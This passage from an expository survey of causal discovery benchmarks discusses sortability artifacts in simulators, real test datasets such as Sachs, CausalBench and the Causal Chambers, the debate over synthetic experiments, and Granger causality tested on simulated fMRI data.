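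Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, looked for a version of this pattern that applies to any graph. They started from the share of each variable's variance that its causes explain. In the valley this share is 0 for rain, ½ for the river and ⅔ for the cellar, which is the correct causal order. Calculating it requires knowing the causes, however, so they used the share that all the other variables explain together, the coefficient of determination:

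R² = 1 − (variance left after regressing the variable on all the others) / (variance of the variable)

Rescaling a variable multiplies the numerator and denominator of its R² by the same factor, so R² stays the same. R²-sortability is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of variance.

In the valley, R² is 0.50 for rain, 0.75 for the river and 0.67 for the cellar. Sorting by increasing R² correctly puts rain before both of its effects, but it puts the cellar before the river, so R²-sortability is 2/3. The river has a higher R² than the cellar because both its cause and its effect help to predict it, while the cellar has only a cause. This matters less in longer chains. With ten variables and the same coefficients and noise, only the last variable is out of place, and R²-sortability is 0.90.

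Reisach and colleagues proved that the R² of the last variable in a chain tends to 1 as the chain grows, provided the average logarithm of the coefficients' absolute values is positive. For coefficients between 0.5 and 2, this average is about 0.16, so the condition holds. Noise then accounts for a share of later variables' variance that shrinks towards zero. After standardisation, each variable in the simulated system almost exactly determines the next, a property few people running such a simulation would choose deliberately.

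They also adapted sortnregress to sort by R². With unlimited data from the valley, this version regresses the cellar on rain, then the river on rain and the cellar. It returns the arrows X→Z, X→Y and Z→Y. One arrow is spurious and another is reversed, so a single mistake in the order gives an SHD of 2.

Sorting by R² was tested on data simulated from 500 Erdős–Rényi and 500 scale-free graphs, each with 20 variables and 40 edges. The simulations used coefficients between 0.5 and 1 and Gaussian noise with unequal variances, and the data were then standardised. Methods were compared by structural intervention distance (SID), with the undirected edges from PC and FGES oriented in those two methods' favour. On the Erdős–Rényi graphs, sorting by R² beat a random order whenever R²-sortability was above 0.5. When R²-sortability was near 1, sorting by R² outperformed PC and matched or outperformed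 FGES. On the scale-free graphs, it outperformed both except where R²-sortability was lowest.

The logarithm of coefficients between 0.5 and 1 averages about −0.31, so the theorem about long chains doesn't apply to these simulations. R²-sortability was still often well above 0.5, perhaps because many variables had several parents and so accumulated variance faster than they would in a chain. In further tests with various ranges of coefficients, average R²-sortability exceeded 0.5 in every setting and was higher with larger coefficients and in scale-free graphs.

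Nobody can remove this pattern by rescaling finished data. The simulator itself has to change.

### Standardising inside the simulator

Some early changes to the simulator removed one pattern and left another. Mooij and colleagues (2020) divided each variable's coefficients by the standard deviation the variable would have if its parents were independent. When Reisach and colleagues tried this on chains of three variables with coefficients between 0.5 and 2, sorting by variance still found the direction 85% of the time. Squires and colleagues (2022) made parents and noise contribute equally to the variance of every variable that has parents. Herman and colleagues found that this removed varsortability but produced reversed R²-sortability, as strong as the original pattern. A method can exploit the reversed pattern just as well by sorting in descending order.

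Ormaniec and colleagues proposed the internally standardised SCM. Their simulator works through the variables in causal order, calculates each one from its parents and noise, and standardises it immediately. Later variables then receive the standardised value. This is how it would generate the valley:

1. Rain is its noise term, which already has variance 1.
2. The river is rain plus noise. The simulator divides the result by √2 to bring its variance from 2 back to 1.
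3. The cellar is the standardised river plus noise. Its variance is also 2, so the simulator again divides by √2.

Both correlations are 0.71, whereas they would have been 0.71 and 0.82 if the simulator had standardised only at the end. The R² values for rain, river and cellar are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.50. Sorting by R² puts rain and river in the right order, puts river and cellar in the wrong order, and leaves rain and cellar tied, so the R²-sortability is exactly 0.5.

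Ormaniec and colleagues proved that in graphs without loops (again ignoring directions), with linear equations and Gaussian noise of equal variance, every graph in an equivalence class can produce the same data with the same coefficients. Knowing how the simulator draws its coefficients therefore no longer helps to orient the remaining edges. They also show that with noise of variance 1, at most m parents per variable and coefficients no larger than w, parents can never explain more than

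1 − 1 / (m²w² + 1)

of a variable's variance. With coefficients up to 2, this limit is 80% for one parent and 98.5% for four. Noise never disappears completely, however long the chain, although variables with many parents can still come close to being determined by them.

In Herman and colleagues' main tests on random graphs, R²-sortability averaged close to 0.5, but single graphs can be far from that average. With coefficients of 1, this simulator gives an R²-sortability of 0 for the fork X←Y→Z and 1 for the head-to-head graph X→Y←Z. Herman and colleagues also found that in denser graphs the average tends to fall below 0.5, toward reversed R²-sortability.

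Ormaniec and colleagues then compared the F1 scores of methods on raw, standardised and internally standardised data. Sorting by variance did best on raw data, and sorting by R² scored lower under internal standardisation, as expected. AVICI, a model pretrained on standardised simulations, showed the same trend as sorting by R², so it may have learned to use the correlation pattern in its training simulations.

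Other methods, including PC and GES, did better on internally standardised data than on ordinary standardised data. The gain for PC and GES was especially large with many variables. NOTEARS also improved, although it still did best on raw data. Ordinary standardisation had therefore made the task easier for methods that could use the correlation pattern and harder for others. Ormaniec and colleagues link this to the vanishing noise.

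Ormaniec and colleagues also concluded that losing varsortability may not be the only reason NOTEARS does badly on standardised data. Standardising removes the order of the variances, but it also makes the noise variances very unequal, and the least-squares score assumes they are equal. To separate the two effects, they built models with an average varsortability of 0.99 but with the noise variances that each kind of standardisation produces. They concluded that the noise variances may explain why NOTEARS did better under internal standardisation. According to *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (Andrews and Kummerfeld, 2024), Ng and colleagues (2024) had also blamed unequal noise variances.

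Internal standardisation has its own restrictions. If the noise variance is 1 and coefficients lie between 0.5 and 2, the correlation between a variable and its only parent is always between 0.45 and 0.89. The experimenter can widen the range of coefficients, but Herman and colleagues warn that the choice of range could still favour some methods. Interventions also take more work to simulate. If someone sets the river level with the sluice, the simulator must still divide by the standard deviations from the undisturbed valley, so it may need to generate observational data first.

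### Drawing the correlations first

Most simulators set the coefficients and noise variances first, and these determine the correlations. Andrews and Kummerfeld's simulator instead starts with a DAG, draws a correlation matrix from among all those that satisfy the independences the DAG implies, and then calculates the coefficients and noise variances that would produce that matrix. They call this method the DAG-adaptation of the Onion method because, like an earlier method for drawing correlation matrices, it builds the matrix one layer at a time.

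Each layer adds one variable. The simulator draws q, the share of the new variable's variance that its parents explain, and then a random direction that divides this influence among the parents. Noise accounts for the remaining share, 1 − q, so the total variance is 1. Because every variable has the same variance, a method can't infer the causal order by sorting the variables by variance.

Andrews and Kummerfeld prove that this procedure samples uniformly from all permitted correlation matrices. With uniform sampling, experimenters don't choose a range for the coefficients, so they can't pick one that favours their own method. They choose only the settings for drawing the graph.

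However, their pseudocode seems to leave a trace of the causal order. When the simulator adds a variable with k parents to a graph of p variables, i of which are already in place, the average share that the parents explain is

k / (k + p − i + 1)

This share increases as fewer variables remain to be added. In the valley it is 1/4 for the river and 1/3 for the cellar. If we give the simulator the reversed chain X←Y←Z, the river's correlation with rain becomes the stronger one on average. The two chains permit exactly the same correlation matrices, so a draw whose uniformity didn't depend on the graph would produce the same distribution of correlations for both. On three-variable chains from this simulator, choosing the direction in which correlations increase would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary standardised simulations and 50% for chance.

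In tests by Herman and colleagues, the onion method left a different pattern in the data, strongly reversed varsortability. This contradicts Andrews and Kummerfeld's claim that their design makes varsortability impossible. Data drawn directly from a correlation matrix can't show varsortability, because every variance is 1, so the most likely explanation seems to be that the two teams generated or scaled the data differently.

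The formula also shows that effects become weak in large sparse graphs. In a graph with 100 variables, if a variable has two parents and enters after 50 others, those parents explain on average only about 4% of its variance. A low score on such data may mean that a method needs more samples, and the design has no setting for making the effects stronger. Andrews and Kummerfeld accept that their simulations don't resemble brain imaging, climate or genetic data. They recommend the design as a common test for general-purpose methods on linear data, partly because papers that use different simulators often report conflicting results for the same methods.

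A uniform draw may not be as neutral as they suggest. It is still a choice about which systems matter, as are CausalArena's equal weights for its graph families.

### A generator without units

Herman and colleagues proposed three properties that a fair generator should have. It should be unitless, so that results don't depend on scales of measurement. It should be "Markov-consistent", meaning the strength of a variable's direct causes should not depend on distant parts of the graph. And it should be unrestricted, so that any effect can be arbitrarily strong or weak relative to the others and to the noise.

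Each of the earlier designs misses at least one of these. In the standardised valley, noise makes up ½ of the river's variance but only ⅓ of the cellar's, purely because the cellar is further down the chain. Ordinary simulations are therefore not Markov-consistent even after standardisation. The onion method isn't Markov-consistent either, because by the formula above, the share of a variable's variance that its parents explain depends on how many variables are still to come. Internal standardisation treats the river and the cellar alike but restricts the strength of their links when the coefficients come from a limited range.

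Herman and colleagues work with the standardised form of a linear model, in which every variable has variance 1. The coefficients a and the noise variance s² of each variable must then satisfy

Σ a_j a_k ρ_jk + s² = 1

where the sum runs over all pairs of parents j and k, including each parent paired with itself, and ρ_jk is their correlation. For a variable with one parent this reduces to a² + s² = 1, so an effect can take any strength from almost nothing to almost complete determination. They propose a distribution for drawing coefficients and noise variances that has all three properties, and extend the approach to time series.

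They argue that data from any SCM should show a mild tendency in the reverse direction, with R² slightly lower for effects than for causes, so they don't aim for an R²-sortability of exactly 0.5. If they are right, a mild reversed pattern isn't a defect in a simulator, and internal standardisation can be realistic even in dense graphs where it doesn't bring R²-sortability to 0.5. Reisach and colleagues, by contrast, treat the R²-sortability of real data as an open question.

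Herman and colleagues' generator has a narrower scope than some of the simulators they criticise. They concentrate on linear equations with Gaussian noise, while Ormaniec and colleagues also tested nonlinear functions. Herman and colleagues leave the choice of graph to the experimenter, although they note that the usual random graphs over-represent some structures. Because the data have no units, this kind of benchmark can't show the benefit of using variance when the scale would be informative, as with the two river gauges.

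Which of these simulators is most realistic depends on how variance and R² behave in real data, and the early evidence is mixed. Lohse and Wahl (2024), whose results Herman and colleagues describe, measured both kinds of sortability in two real time series, one of river flows and one from a laboratory apparatus, and found opposite extremes.

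## Tests on real systems whose causal structure is partly or fully known

Researchers need real systems whose causal structure they can establish independently to test whether a ranking of methods on simulated data holds outside the simulator. For a few systems, experts have agreed on a graph based on earlier research. For others, experimenters can change one variable at a time and see which others respond. The most certain graphs are for devices built for the purpose.

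### Protein signalling and expert consensus

The most widely used real dataset, usually called Sachs, comes from a 2005 study by Sachs et al. It contains the amounts of 11 proteins and other signalling molecules in human immune cells. The instrument measured each cell separately, so the dataset has 7,466 samples, far more than earlier studies whose samples were whole animals or patients. The researchers measured cells under nine conditions, using different chemicals to disturb the signalling.

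Sachs and her co-workers also supplied a consensus network based on the biological literature, which other researchers could use to score their methods' results. Brouillard and colleagues, who include Sachs, report that among papers that used any real data, 35% used only the Sachs dataset.

*OCDB* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of real datasets, lists the network with 17 arrows, so an empty graph has an SHD of 17. Guessing 17 arrows at random gives an average SHD of about 26. The 11 variables form 55 pairs, so randomly guessed adjacencies have an expected precision of 17/55, or 0.31, and joining every pair gives a skeleton F1 of 0.47.

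Brouillard and colleagues report that published scores have levelled off at an SHD of around 12. This is much better than guessing, but only five errors better than returning no arrows at all. If a reversal counts as one error,

SHD = 17 − (correct arrows) + (arrows between pairs that the reference does not join)

Reversed arrows don't appear in this formula, because reversing an arrow costs the same as leaving it out. Very different graphs can therefore have an SHD of 12:

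| Correct | Reversed | Between unjoined pairs | SHD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A biologist could trust every arrow in the first graph. The third joins exactly the right pairs but gets most of the directions wrong.

*Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (2025) compares how well methods recover a causal order. Methods such as SCORE, which use the gradient of the log-density, generally did poorly on Sachs, probably because the data don't meet their assumptions. HOST did best on Sachs. It also did very well on one family of small simulated graphs, but not on the other simulations.

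The reference graph is also in dispute. Brouillard and colleagues note that the network that researchers score against doesn't fully match the one in the 2005 study. Papers often leave out the original network's feedback loops, and the reference varies from one paper to the next. If two proteins influence each other, a DAG can include only one of the two arrows, so a method that finds the other is marked wrong even though that arrow is correct.

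One disputed arrow can matter when scores are close. Changing one arrow in the reference changes any method's SHD by at most 1, but it can raise one method's SHD while lowering another's. A single correction can therefore erase a gap of two between them, and two corrections can reverse it.

The nine conditions can also mislead a method that treats all 7,466 cells as one observational table. Suppose two proteins are independent and each has variance 1, but a chemical raises both by δ in half of the cells. In the pooled data, their correlation is

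(δ²/4) / (1 + δ²/4)

Suppose two proteins are independent within each of two experimental conditions, and one condition raises both by two standard deviations. If equal amounts of data from the two conditions are pooled, the proteins will have a correlation of 0.5. The condition acts as a hidden common cause, and a method that doesn't know about it may draw an arrow between the two proteins. It would be better to use the conditions to test whether a recovered graph predicts the effect of a chemical, but fewer than 5% of studies do this.

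If a dataset has only two variables, common sense can sometimes replace a consensus network. The Tübingen collection consists of pairs such as altitude and average temperature, where few people would doubt which variable causes the other. Blöbaum and colleagues tested methods on 102 of these pairs. Coin flips would get 51 right on average, and usually between 41 and 61. DirectLiNGAM got 50, and the pretrained models Arrow and AVICI got 51 and 56, so none clearly beat chance. SCORE got 64 and FoundCause got 78.

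Some pairs come from the same source, so they are not fully independent evidence. When Blöbaum and colleagues gave such pairs less weight, FoundCause's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 68.4%, slightly below two methods designed specifically for pairs. Telling cause from effect in a pair is also easier than recovering a whole graph, where the method must also decide which variables are connected.

### A simulator built from medical knowledge

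Researchers can also build simulators from expert knowledge. Brouillard and colleagues call the resulting data "pseudo-real" and describe a simulator of neuropathic pain diagnosis that Tu and colleagues built in 2019. Its causal graph is known exactly, as in any simulation, but its variables represent a real medical problem. It can add hidden common causes, missing values and selection bias (for example, records only of people who went to a doctor).

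Some pseudo-real data are a less demanding test. The popular bnlearn collection contains networks from many fields, with probabilities fitted to data. Brouillard and colleagues point out that data from these networks satisfy all the usual assumptions, including the absence of hidden common causes. A high score on them may therefore be little better evidence of performance on real data than a high score on a random graph.

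### Gene perturbations

Biologists can use gene editing to silence one gene in a group of cells, then compare the activity of thousands of other genes with their activity in untreated cells. This lets them test parts of a recovered graph without a reference graph. If the graph correctly includes an arrow from gene A to gene B, silencing A should usually change the activity of B. If the graph is correct and contains no path from A to B, silencing A should leave the activity of B unchanged.

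CausalBench, which Chevalley and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a benchmark based on two large datasets of this kind. (It is unrelated to a later software platform with the same name.) Brouillard and colleagues give the sizes that causal-discovery papers commonly use:

| Cell line | Genes silenced | Cells | Genes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 1,158 | 310,385 | 8,552 |
| RPE1 | 651 | 247,914 | 8,833 |

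Even experiments this large can test only some of the possible arrows. If every intervention silences a different measured gene, researchers can test arrows that start from about 14% of the genes in the K562 data and about 7% in the RPE1 data.

Comparing silenced and untreated cells also doesn't separate direct from indirect effects. In the valley, rainfall affects the water in the cellar only through the river, so a method that returned the false arrow from rain to cellar would pass this test. Showing that the arrow is false would require holding the river level fixed while changing the rain. In a cell, this would mean controlling every gene through which the effect might pass.

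The opposite error, missing a real effect, can also happen. If B doesn't respond when A is silenced, A may have no effect on B, or the intervention may not have worked. Brouillard and colleagues note that products of a silenced gene can persist in the cell, and that researchers don't usually check whether each intervention worked. An intervention can also affect genes other than its target, and measurements often record low activity as zero.

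These datasets also leave out much of the mechanism. They usually record RNA, while biologists describe gene regulation as a network of genes, RNA, enzymes and other proteins. Brouillard and colleagues conclude that causal sufficiency, the assumption that there are no hidden common causes, in a sense never holds in this field. An arrow between two genes may usefully summarize a path through several unmeasured proteins. But a method that assumes causal sufficiency may also draw an arrow between two genes that don't affect each other, because an unmeasured protein controls both.

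When researchers have no suitable interventions, they sometimes compare their graph with a partial reference, such as a database of published gene relationships. Real relationships may be missing from such a database because nobody has studied them, so precision measured against it is likely to be too low.

### Causal Chambers

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built the Causal Chambers to provide real measurements from systems whose causal graph is much harder to dispute. The chambers are small, computer-controlled devices. In the light tunnel, an adjustable lamp shines through two polarising filters that motors can rotate, and sensors measure the brightness of the light that gets through. In the wind tunnel, fans move air through a chamber and sensors measure the results.

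The designers know how the parts are connected, and anyone with a chamber can check an arrow in the causal graph by changing a control and watching the sensors. For example, arrows run from the lamp's brightness and the angle of each filter to the sensor behind the second filter. No arrows run the other way, because covering the sensor doesn't turn a filter.

Even with such a simple mechanism, the graph can be hard to recover from data. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles of the two filters. By a standard law of optics, the light that reaches the last sensor has brightness

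I = I₀ cos²(θ₁ − θ₂)

where I₀ is the brightness when the filters are aligned. Suppose an experimenter keeps the lamp constant and sets both angles at random, with every angle in a half-turn equally likely. Whatever θ₁ is, the difference θ₁ − θ₂ is then equally likely to have any value in a half-turn, so the distribution of I is the same. The brightness is therefore independent of θ₁. By the same argument, it is also independent of θ₂, although the two angles together determine it completely.

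This violates faithfulness, and it arises from ordinary physics and a sensible experimental design. With enough data, PC would delete both arrows in its first round of tests, before conditioning on the other angle. The correlations are also zero, so methods that use only covariances would miss the arrows too. An experimenter could see the effect by holding one filter still and turning the other.

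The chambers are much simpler than a cell. Many of their causal links run directly from a control to a sensor, and the experimenter can set the controls independently. A method that failed on the chambers would be hard to recommend for biology, but one that succeeded might still be unable to handle feedback, hidden common causes or thousands of variables.

### Sortability in a river and a chamber

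The two real time series that Lohse and Wahl found at opposite extremes of sortability both come from systems with a known graph. According to Herman and colleagues, one records river flows, and the positions of the measuring stations give the direction of cause and effect. The other comes from a Causal Chamber.

Sorting by variance would nearly recover the causal order in one of these systems and nearly reverse it in the other. Common simulators produce strong varsortability much more consistently. Two systems are too few to estimate how often each pattern occurs in nature, but they refute the idea that effects always vary more than their causes.

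The R² results depend partly on whether a variable's own past, which often helps to predict its present value, is included as a predictor. Lohse and Wahl left it out and calculated how well the other variables predict each one. By this measure, strong varsortability tended to go with strongly reversed R²-sortability in both real and simulated series. Herman and colleagues suggest that variables with a large variance may depend more on their own past, so leaving it out lowers their R². When they included it, the relationship could change direction, with high varsortability going with high R²-sortability, as in data without a time dimension.

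### Whether the leaders in simulation also lead on real data

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison and conclude that the ranking from their synthetic graphs does not carry over to real tables. FoundCause led on the synthetic graphs but fell well behind CDFM and TabCausal on 13 real tables. CDFM, which led on the real tables, came only fourth on the synthetic graphs, with an F1 of 0.42. TabCausal, however, came second on both.

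The 13 tables are a small and uneven sample of real systems. Four come from one software application, PetShop, under different traffic patterns. Two come from the Causal Chambers, one is Sachs, and the other six cover subjects such as abalone, car fuel consumption, concrete and ozone. Li and colleagues warn that the published graphs rest on expert judgement or experiments, and that nobody has independently verified them as the only true DAGs. Each method's F1 also varied widely between tables.

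Some of these tables are also tiny. The versions of the car and ozone data in Zhou and colleagues have four variables and three arrows each. If a method returns three arrows for such a table, getting one more of them right raises its F1 by 1/3 and its average over 13 tables by 0.026. CDFM's lead of 0.05 over TabCausal corresponds to about two such arrows, so it could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 0.18 over FoundCause corresponds to about seven, which is harder to attribute to chance.

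Among the methods that can use interventional data, TabCausal scored highest when given such data, with an average F1 of 0.46. This average covers only seven tables, four of them from PetShop. On these tables, interventional data improved the results of TabCausal, AVICI, CauScale and SDCD, made little difference to GIES and IGSP, and made CDIS worse.

By contrast, methods rank similarly on CausalArena's synthetic graphs and on the 14 datasets that Blöbaum and colleagues used. Twelve methods appear in both comparisons, if we match GES with GIES, which works like GES when there are no interventions. Of these, FoundCause, TabCausal, GIES and CDFM had the highest F1 on the synthetic graphs, and they led in the same order on the 14 datasets. Across all twelve, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on which version of LiNGAM we use.

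A likely reason for this agreement is that many of the 14 datasets are not fully real. The data for networks such as ASIA, CHILD and INSURANCE come from a model, so the correlation is partly between one simulation and another.

SCORE, a method based on score matching, did much worse on these 14 datasets than earlier simulations would have suggested. Montagna and colleagues had found such methods surprisingly robust in simulations. Here, SCORE had an average F1 of 0.32, barely above the 0.30 of a control based on simple correlations, while PC scored 0.45 and GES 0.51. Relative to the size of the graph, SCORE also made more errors than any other method, including the control. Together with the poor results of similar methods on Sachs, this is fairly good evidence that robustness to one simulated violation at a time doesn't guarantee good results when a real dataset violates several assumptions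 at once.

Rankings may carry over better from simulations designed to resemble the target. *iTAG* (2026) presents a way to generate realistic text that describes a chosen causal graph, for testing methods that extract causal graphs from text. Three algorithms had nearly the same relative performance on the generated texts as on real ones with the same number of variables, with correlations of at least 0.92. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three algorithms and graphs of three to ten variables, and it used a different kind of data.

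*Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset of variable pairs on which nine methods performed much as they did on the Tübingen pairs. The researchers tuned the dataset to reproduce those scores, so the agreement is partly a result of the tuning. To address this, they repeated the tuning with one method left out each time, then compared that method's scores on the synthetic and real pairs. This is a fairer test, but the tuning still uses the other eight methods' scores on the same real pairs.

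Neither CausalArena nor the 14-dataset comparison tests methods on simulations matched to real tables with many variables. CausalArena's synthetic graphs have up to 100 variables and weren't designed to resemble the abalone or PetShop data. A method could therefore change rank because real data are more complicated or because the real tables have fewer variables. Separating these explanations would require simulated tables with the same number of variables, arrows and samples as the real ones. The comparisons above also don't test whether newer simulators, such as those that standardise each variable during generation, predict rankings on real data better than older ones.

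It would also help to specify which simulated ranking should carry over, because some simulation will probably match whatever ranking is found on real data. In *CausalProfiler* (2025), a generator of synthetic benchmarks, DirectLiNGAM outperformed PC and GES in one setting. In a harder setting, PC had the lowest SHD and DirectLiNGAM did much worse, even though the data still came from linear equations, as DirectLiNGAM assumes.

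### The dispute over synthetic experiments

Researchers disagree about how to respond to this uncertainty. Brouillard and colleagues argue that simple synthetic data are much easier than real data, so results on them overstate how well methods work. Many experimenters generate the data with the same kind of model that their method fits. Of the 167 papers that Brouillard and colleagues reviewed, 20% used only purely synthetic data and 62% used some real data, but 80% of the real datasets had 20 variables or fewer.

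Brouillard and colleagues also criticise how researchers use real data. When a real dataset included interventions, 89% of studies did not use them to test the method's predictions. They want researchers to start from problems in biology, neuroscience and the Earth sciences and to judge methods by how well they predict the effects of new interventions. Their review is strong evidence about what researchers do, but it does not measure how far scores fall on real data, and they rely on earlier work for the claim about overstated performance.

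Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) take the opposing view in *Position*, arguing that synthetic experiments are essential for evaluating causal machine learning. This field includes estimating treatment effects and answering counterfactual questions about what would have happened otherwise, as well as causal discovery.

They argue that some answers can only be known in a simulation. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. To illustrate this, they trained CausalNF, a neural method for answering counterfactual questions, on data from two SCMs that produce identical observations but imply different counterfactuals. CausalNF kept learning the same SCM, so its answers were badly wrong when the data came from the other one, a bias that real observations could not have exposed.

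This argument matters less for causal discovery, because experimenters can often check an arrow by intervening, as they do in the light tunnel. Another of their arguments applies fully. Simulations let researchers find out why a method fails by changing one condition at a time, as Yi and colleagues did when they rescaled their data.

Poinsot and colleagues also distrust synthetic data modelled on real data. They tested RealCause, a program that learns from a real dataset and then generates similar data with a chosen treatment effect. In the published example, the true average effect was 4.02 and the error was 0.17. When they repeated the process on the same version of the dataset with 20 random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. With one seed and 100 versions of the dataset, the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The ranking of the methods under test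 also varied so much that the best method in one run could be among the worst in another.

This experiment shows that fitting a simulator to real data doesn't guarantee realistic results. Poinsot and colleagues therefore want researchers to test such generators on purely synthetic data before relying on them. The experiment concerns only one generator and the estimation of treatment effects, so it doesn't show that the pain simulator or bnlearn is unreliable.

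The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Brouillard and colleagues call synthetic data useful and recommend supplementing them with more realistic tests, not replacing them. Poinsot and colleagues write that synthetic data are necessary but not sufficient, because a simulator can include only the complications its designers thought of. Both object to simulations that satisfy every assumption of the method under test, and both want more data from real experiments.

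The remaining disagreement is mainly about priorities when real interventions are scarce. Brouillard and colleagues would turn to pseudo-real data sooner. Poinsot and colleagues would first improve the synthetic experiments. They recommend starting with a small graph and adding one complication at a time, and they ask every experimenter to state exactly which models, questions and datasets the simulator produces, and how often it produces each kind.

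The results on real tables support parts of both positions. FoundCause's fall from first place shows the risk of relying on synthetic scores, but 13 small tables with uncertain graphs aren't enough to show why it fell. Poinsot and colleagues note that existing real datasets come mostly from biology and the social sciences, with few from physics. More devices like the light tunnel would help with both problems, because experimenters can vary one factor at a time, as in a simulation, but with real light and sensors.

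## Tests on simulated brains and on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have long tried to work out from recordings of brain activity which parts of a brain influence which others. They seldom know the true network, so some have tested their methods on simulated brain scans, a small circuit of crab neurons that biologists had already mapped, and a computer chip.

### Granger causality

Many of these tests concern Granger causality, a method that the economist Clive Granger developed for economic data. A signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y if the past of X improves a prediction of Y that already uses the past of Y. Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, measure the improvement as

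G(X→Y) = ln [ (prediction error using the past of Y) / (prediction error using the pasts of Y and X) ]

Suppose we take hourly readings in the valley, and each effect takes an hour:

Y_t = X_{t−1} + ε_Y,  Z_t = Y_{t−1} + ε_Z

Rain (X) is independent noise each hour, and all the noise has variance 1. The river's own past doesn't help predict its level (Y), so the error variance is 2. Adding past rain reduces it to 1, so G is ln 2, or 0.69. Past river levels don't help predict rain, so G in that direction is 0. Time order therefore reveals the direction, which PC and GES could not find with the same kind of Gaussian noise.

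However, past rain also helps to predict the water in the cellar (Z). Including it reduces the error variance from 3 to 2, so G is 0.41 even though no arrow runs from rain to cellar. If the river has been recorded, conditional Granger causality can correct this by including the river in both predictions. The error variance is then 1 with or without the rain, so G is 0.

Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026), in *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, compared the two versions on simulated brain regions. In one simulation, a region sent input to two others that were not connected to each other. As the researchers raised the strength of this input from 20 to 120, the pairwise version first produced a false link between the two receiving regions at 40, and the conditional version at 100. In another simulation, they fixed the connections between two regions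 and changed only the outside input to one of them. G was very small when this input was weak, rose as the input increased, and fell to zero when the input was strong enough to saturate the region. G can therefore change without any change in the connections.

### Simulated brain scans

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which usually peak four to six seconds after neurons become active. In 2011, Stephen Smith and his colleagues at Oxford compared many methods on simulated fMRI data from known networks. The FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim* summarises the results and provides the data from all 28 simulations. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI* (2018) calls the 2011 comparison the most extensive simulation study of its kind.

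Schwab, Harbord and colleagues (2018), in *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models*, reused the simulator and describe how it works. In the basic version, with five regions, it generates data as follows:

1. Each region receives an input that switches on and off at random, staying on for a few seconds at a time.
2. Activity spreads along the arrows of the chosen network with a lag of about 50 milliseconds.
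3. A model of blood flow turns each region's activity into an fMRI signal. The timing of this response varies between regions, with a standard deviation of half a second.
4. The simulator adds measurement noise and records one value every three seconds for ten minutes, which gives 200 values per region.

With good-quality data, several methods were good at detecting which regions were connected, including partial correlation, a regularised version of it, and several that search for a Bayesian network (a DAG with probabilities attached). The directions of the connections were much harder to find. The Oxford group describes one measure, Patel's τ, as reasonably successful at this, but lag-based methods such as Granger causality performed very poorly.

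This is partly because the interval between recordings is 60 times the neural lag, and the typical variation in blood timing is ten times the lag. Suppose region A drives region B, but A's blood response peaks after 5.5 seconds and B's after 5. B's signal then peaks 0.45 seconds before A's, so a method that relies on time order may give the wrong direction.

Schwab and colleagues tested their own method, which uses simultaneous relationships instead of lags, on networks where two of the driving regions had a slower blood response than the regions they drove. It found the true direction 72% to 77% of the time when the responses were 0.4 to 0.8 seconds apart. With larger gaps it missed more arrows but didn't reverse more of them. Slow blood responses are therefore a more serious problem for lag-based methods than for causal discovery in general.

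A researcher has to decide which parts of the scan to average into each variable. The Oxford group found that inaccurate region boundaries were "extremely damaging" to the recovered network.

For example, suppose three regions have the same equations as the original valley, X→Y→Z, so the partial correlation of X and Z given Y is 0. Suppose also that the boundary of the middle region is wrong, and half of its recorded signal comes from an unrelated neighbour with the same variance as Y. Conditioning on this mixture only partly blocks the path, leaving a partial correlation of 0.41 between X and Z. With 200 samples, PC would almost certainly keep a false edge between X and Z, and more data would make that edge look more certain.

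### Whether the simulator favoured some methods

The Oxford simulator is based on dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which is also a method for analysing fMRI data. Friston, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Network discovery with DCM*, describe its two parts, a model of how regions influence one another and a model of how their activity changes blood flow. In a simple form, the first part is

dx/dt = Ax + Cu

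where x is the activity of the regions, u is the outside input, and each entry of A is the strength of one region's influence on another. DCM fits such models to the data and chooses the network with the most support. Unlike a DAG, this network can contain loops.

Jason Smith (not the Oxford Smith), Chen and colleagues object in *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI* (2013) that the Oxford comparison accounted for the location and strength of the simulated connections, but not the kind of interaction they represented. Different methods are designed to find different kinds, and they argue that showing a method fails is trivial if the simulator doesn't produce the kind it was designed to find. They would compare methods on the same simulated data only if the methods' mathematical models of a connection are compatible.

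They then derived one equation that fits three methods and used it to simulate data. The methods were a version of DCM, an autoregressive model (the kind Granger causality is based on), and a model that switches between several sets of connections. All three estimated the connections better than chance, and the switching model was the most accurate in every comparison.

This is a good objection to treating the Oxford results as a general ranking of methods. It matters less to someone who has real scans taken three seconds apart and wants to know whether Granger causality will work on them. That person mainly needs to know whether the simulated timings are realistic, which is uncertain. Schwab and his co-workers call the settings for neural activity "rather ad hoc", and in a later network they increased the neural lag to 500 milliseconds, which they considered more reasonable for whole populations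 of neurons. The longer lag is still only a quarter of the two seconds between scans in that simulation.

In one test, DCM did little better than guessing even on data from its own model. Cao, Sandstede and Luo (2019), in *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI*, ran the test with the Oxford code and a network of five regions, and DCM's area under the ROC curve was 0.56. Their own method, which uses the same equation for neural activity but a simpler model of blood flow, scored 0.77. DCM took more than 24 hours to run, compared with 19 seconds for theirs.

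The developers of a competing method ran this test. Researchers usually use DCM to compare a few networks they already consider plausible, but here it had to estimate every possible connection, although the developers specified which regions received the outside input. Still, the result shows that a method can have the right kind of model and recover the network badly, perhaps because several networks produce similar scans once the blood response has blurred the activity.

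### A crab's stomach

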